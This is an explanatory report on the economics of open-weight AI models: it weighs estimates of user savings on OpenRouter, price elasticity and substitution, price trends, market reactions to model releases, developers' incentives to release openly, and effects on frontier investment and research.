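Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT and the Linux Foundation, and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of open and closed models through one connection. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credits its customers buy and otherwise passes on the prices that inference providers set. It also publishes how many tokens each model handles every day. OpenAI and its rivals rarely publish such figures, and nobody can count the tokens that people generate on their own machines, so OpenRouter is one of the few places where researchers can compare open and closed models. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for language models sold through APIs.

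From May to September 2025, open models accounted for about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens but only about 4% of its revenue. The average price of a million input tokens (the text a user sends), weighted by use, was $1.86 on closed models and $0.23 on open ones. Output tokens cost more, but there are far fewer of them.

Nagle and Yue then matched the models with their scores on four benchmarks. GPQA consists of PhD-level science questions, MMLU Pro tests knowledge of 14 subjects, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. LM Arena ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA. Among models with similar prices and scores, open ones were used 63% to 88% less.

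### Two simulations in opposite directions

The first simulation estimates how much users of closed models could have saved. For each week from June to August 2025, Nagle and Yue looked for an open model that was cheaper than a given closed model and scored higher on a benchmark. If they found one, they moved all of the closed model's tokens to it. Otherwise, they left its users where they were. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, cost $2.00 per million tokens and answered 67% of the GPQA questions correctly. Qwen3 235B cost $0.18 and answered 75% correctly, so the simulation moved GPT-4.1's users to a cheaper open model.

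Several open models were often better and cheaper than a given closed model, so Nagle and Yue tried three rules for choosing one: the highest score, the lowest price, and the best ratio of score to price. They applied each rule to each benchmark. On average, 79% of closed-model tokens had a better and cheaper open alternative. Their low, middle and high cases were savings of 57.4%, 70.6% and 80.0% of total spending.

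To extend this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue used spending estimates from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures of $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve to those two numbers, which gave $35.1 billion for all of 2025, and 70.6% of that is $24.8 billion.

The market size is the weakest part of the estimate. Assuming linear rather than exponential growth between the same two Menlo figures gives $21.2 billion for 2025, which would cut the saving to about $15 billion. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe the Menlo figures as a rise from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year, which sounds like an annual rate of spending measured at two points in time. If so, the same kind of exponential growth gives a 2025 total of only about $9.5 billion,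 and both of Nagle and Yue's market-wide estimates would shrink by nearly three quarters. But Nagle and Yue also estimated the market from Google's token counts and from OpenAI's revenue, and got $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion respectively.

In their second simulation, Nagle and Yue removed the open models and moved each one's users to the cheapest closed model that scored at least as well. This raised those users' bills by about $2 million to $6 million a year, or 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter. The same percentages of a $35.1 billion market are between $350 million and $1.23 billion.

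This second estimate is a counterfactual benefit because it assumes the weights are unavailable and their users switch to the best alternative. The first estimate assumes the weights remain available and people make different choices. If a government had banned open weights in 2025, users of closed models would not have lost $24.8 billion, because they were not saving it. They would have lost the chance to save it later, which is worth something only if they would eventually have switched.

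Nagle and Yue point out that some users could have saved money by moving to a newer and cheaper closed model, so some of the $24.8 billion doesn't require open weights. Some of it may not be a saving, because users may have had good reasons to pay more. Nagle and Yue list several, including the work of rewriting prompts, having a supplier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and qualities that benchmarks miss. They present their estimate as the value customers place on these factors, though some customers may be unaware of the alternatives.

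Claude Sonnet was among the closed models that the simulation replaced with open ones. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic earned $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that OpenRouter customers spent on models from the ten largest developers. A programmer who pays for Claude to edit a large codebase may do worse with an open model that scores higher on contest problems, in which case part of the estimated saving is what the programmer pays for better work.

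The larger figure gets more attention partly because it is at least 20 times the smaller one, and partly because it is reported more prominently. The paper's abstract includes the $24.8 billion estimate but not the smaller one, which has no table of its own. Eastwood's article for MIT's business school, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, also includes only the larger figure, rounded to $25 billion, though it reports Nagle's warning that this figure ignores the cost of switching. The larger figure is also the relevant one for a manager who wants to cut a company's AI bill.

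### The cheapest adequate closed model

The second simulation amounts to a simple formula for the realised saving, which is what present users of open-weight models save:

realised saving = tokens used × (price of the cheapest adequate closed model − price of the open model)

Suppose a company sends 10 billion tokens a month to an open model at $0.23 per million, and pays $2,300. The cheapest closed model that could do the job charges $0.40 per million, or $4,000 a month, so the company saves $1,700 a month. If it instead calculated the saving from the average closed price of $1.86 per million, or $18,600 a month, it would claim to save $16,300, almost ten times the actual saving.

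Both averages are correct, but $1.86 is what users of closed models chose to pay, often for the most capable models. A company content with a mid-sized Qwen model would not have bought Claude Opus if Qwen had disappeared.

Using the average closed price to estimate savings produces just as large an error for the whole market. Open models took 4.18% of OpenRouter's revenue. At the average closed price, their users would have paid about eight times as much, adding 30% to all spending on the site. In a $35.1 billion market, that is $10.4 billion, compared with Nagle and Yue's estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion. Their range implies that open-model users' bills would have risen by about 24% to 84%, and that the cheapest adequate closed models cost roughly 29 to 42 cents per million tokens.

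Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for capability with an index of several benchmarks, and found open models 87% to 90% cheaper than closed ones of equal intelligence. At an 87% discount, an open price of $0.23 corresponds to a closed price of about $1.70, close to the $1.86 average. This is consistent with the much smaller realised saving, because they compared open models with a typical closed model, not the cheapest. They also found that prices could differ by up to a hundredfold among models of nearly any given intelligence.

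Some closed models were cheaper than popular open ones. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens for OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, reports that customers paid an average of $0.15 per million tokens for Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash and $0.39 for a version of the open DeepSeek V3. Customers who used that DeepSeek model for a job Gemini could have done equally well saved no money, though they may have had other reasons for choosing it.

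The estimate depends on which closed models count as adequate replacements. Nagle and Yue required the closed model to match the open model's benchmark score. Users who would accept a slightly weaker model would lose less than Nagle and Yue calculated. Users who are not allowed to send their data to an outside company would lose much more, because no closed API is adequate for them at any price. The formula also holds closed prices fixed, although closed developers might charge more if they had no open competitors. If the market was as large as Nagle and Yue assumed, $350 million to $1.23 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of one benefit, the money that API customers with a closed alternative saved in 2025.

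### When a higher price means less use

Nagle and Yue assumed that users would buy the same number of tokens at the higher price. In practice, people would drop some uses that are worthwhile at 23 cents per million tokens but not at 40 cents. Economists account for this by measuring consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays for it.

When a price rises, the buyer's loss of surplus is at most the price increase times the old quantity, because the buyer could keep buying as much as before and pay the difference. The loss is at least the price increase times the new quantity, because the buyer pays that much more for the tokens they still buy and also loses any surplus from the uses they gave up.

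The size of the loss between these limits depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of one, customers spend the same total whatever the price, so the company in the example would still spend $2,300 a month but get fewer tokens.

| | Closed replacement at $0.40 | Closed replacement at $1.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens bought before | 10 billion | 10 billion |
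| Tokens bought after | 5.75 billion | 1.24 billion |
| Lowest possible loss | $978 | $2,016 |
| Loss at an elasticity of one | $1,273 | $4,807 |
| Highest possible loss | $1,700 | $16,300 |

The formula for realised saving gives the highest possible loss because it assumes that people would buy just as much at the higher price. This matters little when the replacement costs slightly more, but the formula can overstate the loss more than threefold when it costs eight times as much, even if that price is the right one. Using an average closed price inflates the result further because it assumes too expensive an alternative. If demand had an elasticity of one, Nagle and Yue's range for realised saving would fall to about $315 million to $890 million.

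### How strongly does use respond to price?

Estimates of the elasticity vary widely, mainly because researchers compare different things. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that run the same open model at different prices. The model's quality is the same, so differences in its use between providers are more likely to reflect price. After accounting for each provider's usual popularity and each day's demand for each model, they found an elasticity of 1.11, so a provider that raised its price by 10% would lose about 11% of its tokens.

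Many of those tokens would go to another company running the same model. OpenRouter also tends to route requests to cheaper providers unless the customer chooses one, so some of the response to price comes from its software. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total demand for AI responds much less in the short run, although cheaper tokens may lead people to use far more of them over several years.

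Aubakirova and colleagues compared models' prices with their use and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They read this as a sign that demand is insensitive to price. But expensive models are usually better, and people use better models more. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly 40 times as much as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and handled about 9,000 times as many tokens. The trend across models is nearly flat because higher prices discourage use while higher quality encourages it, and the two effects largely cancel out.

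The same bias appears when other researchers leave out quality. Demirer and colleagues' estimate was 0.55 when they compared different models directly and 1.08 when they compared providers of the same model. In Nagle and Yue's data, the estimate was 0.58 without benchmark scores and 1.09 with all of them, though the second estimate covered only 82 models and the first covered 264.

If all open-weight models became unavailable, the relevant elasticity would be that of total AI use with respect to price, which is probably well below one in the short run. The loss would therefore be near the top of the possible range, so Nagle and Yue's assumption that the quantity used stays fixed is a smaller problem than their choice of market size. Over a longer period, use would fall further, and the assumption would overstate the loss by more.

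### Do cheap models replace others or create new uses?

When users replace a more expensive model with a cheap one, they save money on tokens they would have bought anyway. They also benefit when the cheap model makes new uses worthwhile, but the formula overstates this gain because they would not have paid the higher price for those uses.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked for both effects in daily model use on OpenRouter around three launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, while use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly changed. When Google released the cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use soon exceeded that of every comparable model, without a visible drop in their use. Fradkin interprets this as new demand. Demirer and colleagues later found the same contrast in data covering more launches.

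This method cannot rule out coincidences. OpenRouter was growing fast, so a rival could have lost customers to Gemini while gaining others, and one large app joining the site would look like new demand. The models in all three launches were also closed. Still, Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and inexpensive, like the popular small open models. If those open models also attract mostly new uses, multiplying their tokens by a price gap overstates what their users would lose without them.

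Fradkin also found that popular apps mix models. Two coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek at the same time. An app that already works with several models can replace one of them without much engineering, which supports low estimates of the loss. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service mix models less. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of these firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave over 90% of their work to one model.

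Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tests more directly whether users of open models treat closed ones as substitutes. Individual models' prices barely changed between August 2025 and February 2026, so Lisk grouped 53 models into 20 products by developer and tier, such as a developer's flagship models. A product's average price changes as models enter or leave the group and users switch between them. Lisk estimated how a price rise for one product would affect demand for the others.

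A 10% rise in one product's price raised demand for another product of the same kind, open or closed, by about 1.3%, and for a product of the other kind by less than 0.1%. Users were therefore about 15 times as responsive to prices within their own group as between groups. If that is right, losing one open model would harm its users little, but losing all of them would push users to products they now rarely treat as alternatives. A closed model with the same benchmark score might then suit them less well than the formula assumes.

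Lisk had to assume how much AI use takes place outside OpenRouter, and the baseline set it equal to use on the site. With half as much outside use, the ratio barely changed, but the estimated price response of a product rose from 0.78 to 1.10. With 50% more, the ratio jumped to 52, and with twice as much the model broke down. The model also sorts AI models into only two groups, open and closed. Open models are mostly cheap and closed ones mostly expensive, so price may explain part of the divide between them. If so, a cheap closed model would be a better substitute for an open one than Lisk's ratio suggests.

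### How far the 2025 figures are out of date

Closed models no longer dominate OpenRouter. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the site's ten most-used in August 2026, including all of the top seven, according to NeuronFeed, a news site that summarised Mozilla's report. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026), an investor's blog post, and *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (SnipVote, 2026), an AI-written summary of a Hugging Face post, give shares for the whole site.

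| Period | Open models' share of OpenRouter tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 21% on average | Nagle and Yue |
| August 2025 | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | About a third | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | 69%, among models the data name | Tunguz |
| November 2026 | 72% | SnipVote |

The 2025 figures vary, perhaps because researchers treated free requests and hard-to-identify models differently, but none is close to 70%. The change extends beyond OpenRouter. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel.

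Users of open models on OpenRouter must be saving much more in total than they did in 2025. Total use of the platform has grown from 3.2 trillion tokens a week in late August 2025, by Lisk's count, to 210 trillion in the week ending 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), and open models handle a larger share of it. But the price gap has narrowed. SnipVote says open models now cost about a quarter as much as closed ones, compared with about an eighth in Nagle and Yue's data.

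If 72% of tokens go to open models and closed tokens cost four times as much, open models receive about 39% of spending, up from 4%. If losing open-weight models would still raise their users' bills by 24% to 84%, the realised saving would be 9% to 32% of all spending on the site, compared with 1.0% to 3.5% in 2025. This is a rough guess, because nobody has published a new estimate of what the cheapest adequate closed model would cost, and better small closed models may have lowered that price.

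The update also counts many tokens that people would not buy at a higher price. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* compares a week in January 2026 with one in November. Use rose 44-fold and spending 7.6-fold, so the average price per token fell by 83%. The average falls when users move to cheaper models, even if no provider cuts its prices, so we can't tell from these totals how much of the growth low prices caused. But at January's average price, the November tokens would have cost almost six times what customers paid, and few customers would have paid that much. The formula therefore overstates the true benefit by more than it did in 2025.

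The $24.8 billion estimate of unrealised savings is now too high, at least as a share of spending on OpenRouter. Many customers have since made the switch that Nagle and Yue simulated, so part of that saving has been realised. Those who still pay for closed models have turned down cheaper alternatives for another year, which suggests that a larger share of them have a reason that benchmarks don't capture.

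### What OpenRouter cannot represent

OpenRouter's users are mostly developers, many of them at startups. Large companies usually buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and people who subscribe to ChatGPT don't appear in the data. Nagle and Yue argue that customers who choose a service for switching between models are unusually willing to use open ones, so closed models probably dominate even more elsewhere. Scaling up from OpenRouter may therefore overstate how much the rest of the market uses open models, which would make the estimate of the unrealised saving too low and the estimate of the realised saving too high.

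OpenRouter's data also exclude everyone who runs a model on their own computers. Aubakirova and colleagues note that small models are the ones people most often run themselves, so these models' falling share on OpenRouter may not mean that people use them less. Companies that host their own models pay for hardware and staff instead of tokens. Some save a lot, but others may pay more than a closed API would charge because they want to keep their data in-house. The formula would give these companies a negative saving, although open weights are worth a great deal to them. Nagle and Yue also left out fine-tuned models, which are among the hardest to replace.

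People also use open models on OpenRouter for an unusual mix of work. In 2025, more than half of these models' tokens went to roleplay, such as interactive stories and conversations with invented characters. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models appeal to these users partly because their content filters are looser. If a closed model refuses to write a story, its price is irrelevant, and a user without an open model would lose the value of the story.

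A saving based on one week's tokens could be far too high or too low a month later, because a few models can dominate the totals and their use can change quickly. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026 put a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, down 28% from the week before. That fall of about 30 trillion tokens is more than nine times what the whole site handled in a week of August 2025. Use of Hy3, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, rose more than tenfold after its open release, according to Caixin Global's *Business Brief (Aug. 3)* (2026).

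According to Minevich (2026), in *The AI ‘death zone’ is here*, Chinese developers make many of OpenRouter's leading models, including all of the top five in July 2026. Yicai Global reported that the leading Chinese models accounted for 111 of the 210 trillion tokens in that November week. A ban on Chinese models alone would therefore affect a large part of the realised saving on OpenRouter. The number of open-model tokens used on the large cloud services is unknown. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, could find no figures from Amazon or Microsoft that separate open models from closed ones, and calls all the existing measurements "incredibly imprecise".

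## Do open-weight models change prices and investment across the industry?

Adding up the savings of people who use open-weight models leaves out the effects on everyone else. A law firm that has only used Claude may pay less for it because Anthropic has to compete with Qwen. The firm may also get a better Claude if Anthropic's engineers learn something from a rival's release, or a worse one if competition leaves Anthropic with less money for research.

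The effect on prices could easily be larger than the direct savings from using open models, because most spending goes to closed models. Nagle and Yue's figures imply that closed models took about $33.6 billion of a $35.1 billion market in 2025. If competition from open models had kept closed prices 10% lower than they would otherwise have been, customers of closed models would have saved about $3.7 billion. That is three to eleven times Nagle and Yue's estimate of what users of open models saved.

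The 10% is only an illustration, and most of the $3.7 billion would be a transfer from sellers to customers who would have bought anyway. The net gain to society would be the value of the extra use at the lower price. The companies that fund the next closed models would lose about as much as customers saved, so the effects on prices and investment have to be considered together.

### Why have prices fallen?

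The price of a given level of ability can fall because chips get cheaper, because better methods produce the same answer with less computation, or because sellers accept smaller profit margins. Competition most directly affects margins, and open models are only one source of competition.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of better hardware, better methods and shrinking margins on prices. They used the cost of running each model through a benchmark to estimate how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They assumed that open-weight models sell at close to cost because any company can host them, so their prices should mainly follow technology. Dividing the open-model trend by the improvement in hardware gives the contribution of better methods, and dividing the closed-model trend by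 the open-model trend gives the contribution of shrinking margins.

Their results allow a rough version of this calculation, using all models as a proxy for closed ones. The calculation covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Multiplying the effects of the three causes gives the total, apart from rounding.

| | Science questions (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
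|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall in price | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Smaller margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last row is very uncertain. On the science questions, the 90% confidence interval for the yearly fall runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold for all models and from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold for open ones, so the data are compatible with no change in margins. The intervals for mathematics also overlap.

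Even a precise figure would not isolate the effect of competition from open models, since OpenAI may also cut its margins to compete with Google. The calculation could also miss part of the effect of open models. If a closed developer learns a cheaper technique from an open release, the calculation attributes the saving to a better method, even though the release caused it.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) gives competition a larger role. Du collected 62 prices of well-known models from 2020 to 2026 and found that the trend changed most on 1 May 2024, which Du treats as the start of a "competition-driven" decline. That month OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed model that cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million tokens, and DeepSeek released its open V2 at $0.14. The test cannot show which release changed the trend. Du's p-value of 0.005 also overstates the evidence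 for a change, because it is correct only for a date chosen in advance, and Du selected this one from many candidates.

Du finds that prices halve every 1.1 years among cheap models but follow no clear trend among flagship models, as one would expect if open models compete mainly at the cheap end. But Du sorted the models by price, so a line of flagship models that became much cheaper would have moved into another group.

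Closed developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found one such cut in their data, and Demirer and colleagues describe closed prices as higher and more stable than those of open models, where more than 20 hosts sometimes compete to serve a single model. Closed developers therefore mostly compete by releasing cheaper new models. OpenAI made an exception on 30 July 2026, when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Lv (2026), in *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift*. Open models on OpenRouter had averaged $0.23 in mid-2025.

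Lv links the cut to pressure from cheap Chinese models, and DeepSeek launched the official version of V4 Flash on the same day. If that pressure caused the whole cut, Luna customers who had never used an open model saved four fifths of their bill because of it. But Google released a fast closed model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, at about the same time, and OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna. Prices for open models can also rise. DeepSeek announced a "significant" increase a week later, and Zhipu, the company behind GLM, had raised its prices by 83% in the first quarter.

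None of this evidence isolates the effect of open competition on closed-model prices. A study could do so by checking whether those prices fell further for jobs where an open model had just become good enough than for jobs where none had.

### How did markets react to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, including companies that release no models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, October 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compares two Chinese releases that unsettled investors. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for a comparable model. Moonshot charged $3 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.

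| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (pre-listing futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (pre-listing futures) | No data | −1.8% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga thinks R1 made investors expect less demand for chips, because DeepSeek reported very low costs. Kimi K3 was much less of a bargain, since it cost only 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests and was about half as fast. Taboga thinks investors reacted instead to the news that another company could supply a near-frontier model, which hurt Zhipu and MiniMax most because they sell similar models and have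 few other businesses. This fits Lisk's finding that customers mostly switch from one open model to another, or from one closed model to another.

Taboga presents the figures as descriptive. Both periods fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the US–Iran war. K3, a strong new Chinese model, was also not yet open when investors reacted to it, though Moonshot had promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Zhipu's shares might have fallen nearly as far if Moonshot had announced that K3 would stay closed.

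*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) covers more releases and looks at US government bonds. Fifteen days after closed releases, yields on 30-year bonds were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower, and after open releases they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. Investors may have drawn different conclusions from the two kinds of release. But long-term yields depend on expected growth, inflation and government borrowing, so these changes don't show whether anyone expected less investment in AI. Many of the periods studied also overlap, and the result for open releases is the weaker of the two.

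### Did open models take business from closed ones?

Taboga also reports use of the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

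Use of the labs' models grew almost fortyfold while their share collapsed, with nearly all of the fall in share coming in the last six months. Taboga takes this as a sign that cheaper models enlarged the market. The labs did not lose business in absolute terms, but they may have missed out on business they would otherwise have won.

The effect of open models on the labs' volume is the 13.2 trillion tokens the labs handled minus what they would have handled without open models. If they had kept 64% of the same total, they would have handled 37 trillion, so open models would have reduced their volume by 24 trillion. That is an extreme case, because many customers would not have bought those tokens at closed-model prices. If open models attracted only new kinds of use, the effect would be zero. The effect could be positive if developers came to OpenRouter for DeepSeek and then also started using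 Claude. If the labs would have handled only 9 trillion tokens without those developers, open models would have added about 4 trillion.

All three cases are consistent with the table and with the growth in Nvidia's revenue from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Taboga calls that growth an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption. Demirer and colleagues doubted that AI demand responds to price this strongly in the short run. Much of the growth probably comes from better models and from agents that use many more tokens per task, and both would have arrived without open weights.

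### What do developers gain from openness?

Lower prices and knowledge for rivals benefit other people, so a developer needs its own reason to release a model. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate what those reasons are worth. They use a structural model, a set of equations that describe how people choose, with numbers estimated from their actual choices. The data cover 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. Each has an openness score from 0 to 1, the average of six marks for criteria such as its licence and how much its developer discloses about the training data.

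Jamison and Yu use one equation to predict how many people on Hugging Face build on a model, given its quality, openness and price. They use another to predict the quality of the developer's next model from its size, the current model's quality and the number of people who built on the current model. They assume that each developer chose the openness that served it best, so the cost of being slightly more open equals the extra benefit now plus the extra benefit later. They estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost, and infer that developers expect the rest from better future models that attract more users.

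A model like this can simulate a world in which a company chose differently. Suppose Alibaba had released a Qwen model of quality 0.2, slightly above the median, under a non-commercial licence instead of a permissive one. Its openness score would be a sixth of a point lower, and the equations imply that the odds of a developer choosing it would be about 44% lower. If 200 people would have built on it under the permissive licence, about 112 would under the non-commercial one. This loss of users would lower the next Qwen's quality by about 0.04. Rivals would gain users and might change their own openness, so the researcher recalculates until no company would gain by changing again. The simulated effect is the difference between that outcome and the real one.

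Jamison and Yu don't run such an experiment. Their simulations generate artificial data from known values and confirm that their method can recover those values. They could not simulate a world without open weights, because every model in their data had public weights. Their estimates therefore concern degrees of openness among models already released. Closed models appear only as part of an outside option, which the researchers set at a third of the market.

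Their cost figures are also in the model's own units, not dollars. To calculate the costs, they assumed a short-term benefit of 2.5 per user, but the next step of their method estimated that benefit at about 0.03. Repeating the steps until the two agreed proved unstable. Starting from 1 or 5, they still found that short-term benefits could not explain openness, but how far those benefits fall short is doubtful. The conclusion that future benefits make up the difference assumes that nothing else does. A company might instead release a model openly for publicity or out of conviction, or because few people would pay for it.

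### How much do rivals learn from released models?

Jamison and Yu measure what a developer learns from its own users, but competitors learn too. *Kimi K3*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects, traces part of K3's design to a method that academics introduced in late 2024. Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron have since adopted related designs. The method spread through published research, so all three developers might have learned of it even if no company had released weights.

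*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring part of what newcomers gain by giving some of them a developer's scripts and testing tools, then comparing their costs with those of newcomers who start from the same model without these materials. The difference would be the value of the materials, but it would not show how the original developer responds to stronger rivals. According to Jamison and Yu, Xu, Wang and colleagues' theory is that newcomers' learning can reduce investment and leave people worse off.

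Governments can also try to change a developer's choice. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse a developer that chooses how open to make a model and a specialist that then fine-tunes it. A regulator sets a threshold for openness and a penalty for falling short. If the specialist's version performs equally well either way, the developer stays closed whenever

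penalty < threshold × (revenue given up + cost of preparing the release − gain in reputation − hosting costs saved)

Suppose the four amounts in brackets are 0.5, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the threshold is 0.5. The penalty then has to exceed about 0.70 to make the developer release more. A smaller penalty is a pure loss, because the developer pays it and releases nothing more. A large enough penalty can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much. If the model is strong, the specialist gains at the developer's expense.

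These numbers are illustrative. The game begins after the developer has built its model, so the theory cannot show whether a strict rule would have discouraged the developer from building it, which is the most important question for investment.

### Do free models undercut frontier research?

Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. He made the claim in a post of 17 July 2026, which onusoz (2026) reproduces. In an earlier essay, which Willison (2026) quotes, Ball wrote that labs recover their costs by earning high margins on a new model for a few months, until competitors catch up. Lambert agrees that strong open models leave labs less profit to reinvest and lead investors to value the labs less.

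How much open models reduce a lab's profit depends on who else is competing. In a hypothetical example, a lab spends 1,000 to develop a model and sells it for a year. It earns 300 a month while the model has no rival, 100 once another closed lab matches it, and 50 once an equally good open model exists.

| Competition | Profit over the year, before the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3,600 |
| Open model after four months | 1,600 |
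| Closed rival after three months | 1,800 |
| Both | 1,400 |

The open model appears to cost the lab 2,000 compared with no competition. But if a closed rival would have arrived anyway, the open model costs the lab 400, and developing the lab's own model is still profitable. Ball's argument is therefore strongest if open models catch up very quickly or if closed labs would otherwise compete little on price.

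Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, replies that free products often move profit elsewhere without destroying it. Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does, became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies earn money from the services around it. The July open letter, in the copy Microsoft (2026) published, likewise describes open-source software as "a shared foundation of knowledge" on which American engineers and entrepreneurs built. Taboga adds that since R1, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have all released open models while selling other products.

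Stout also argues that free substitutes are no threat if customers still pay for frontier models, and that if customers switch, the premium was not worth paying. But Stout overlooks how soon customers may switch. If they pay for a new model for only three months, the revenue may not cover the cost of developing it. Each customer's choice can be sensible and still leave the developer too little money for the next model.

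The comparison with Linux has a further weakness. Engineers can contribute their own time to free software, but Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy, and asks who will pay. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* stresses that running a model costs money too. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Although Linux is good evidence that companies can profit from services built on something free, it is weak evidence that they will keep paying for ever larger training runs and giving away the results.

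Frontier labs may be able to pay for their models without serving most of the market. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports an investor's prediction that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries. If each of the remaining queries cost 20 times as much, they would still bring in just over half of the revenue.

Lambert accepts that open models slow progress at the frontier but thinks this is good on balance, because it leaves more time to solve safety problems and spreads power among more companies. Lambert also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies. Evidence about investment could settle how large the slowdown is, but not whether it is good on balance.

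The most useful evidence for Ball's case would be monthly revenue and running costs for individual models, which the labs hold. The data would have to show that profits fall further when an open model catches up than when a closed one does. Researchers would also need to find that labs then raise less money or order less computing than they do after an equally strong closed release. Stout's case needs evidence that companies such as Alibaba and Nvidia earn enough from cloud services and chips to keep paying for open models as training costs rise. The growth in Nvidia's revenue rules out a collapse in spending since R1, but spending might have grown faster without open models. According to Lambert, K3 is the closest an open model has come to the frontier since R1, so the spending data between the two releases mostly cover a period when the pressure that worries Ball was weaker.

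## Did releasing model weights cause more research?

The number of papers that use open-weight models has grown quickly, but so has AI research in general, so this growth alone does not show that releasing weights caused more research. Showing that requires an estimate of what would have happened without a release. Economists often make such estimates with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, applied this method to Meta's release of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, on 24 February 2023, and found that language-model researchers became much more active afterward. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but several other causes could have produced the same rise.

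### How difference-in-differences works

In a constructed example, language-model researchers make an average of 10 code changes a week before a release and 16 afterwards. Over the same period, programmers who don't work on AI go from 8 to 9.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model researchers | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Other programmers | 8 | 9 | +1 |

A simple comparison of before and after would credit the release with 6. That ignores whatever made everyone slightly busier. Comparing the two groups afterwards would credit it with 7, although the researchers were already 2 ahead. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

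effect = (16 − 10) − (9 − 8) = 5

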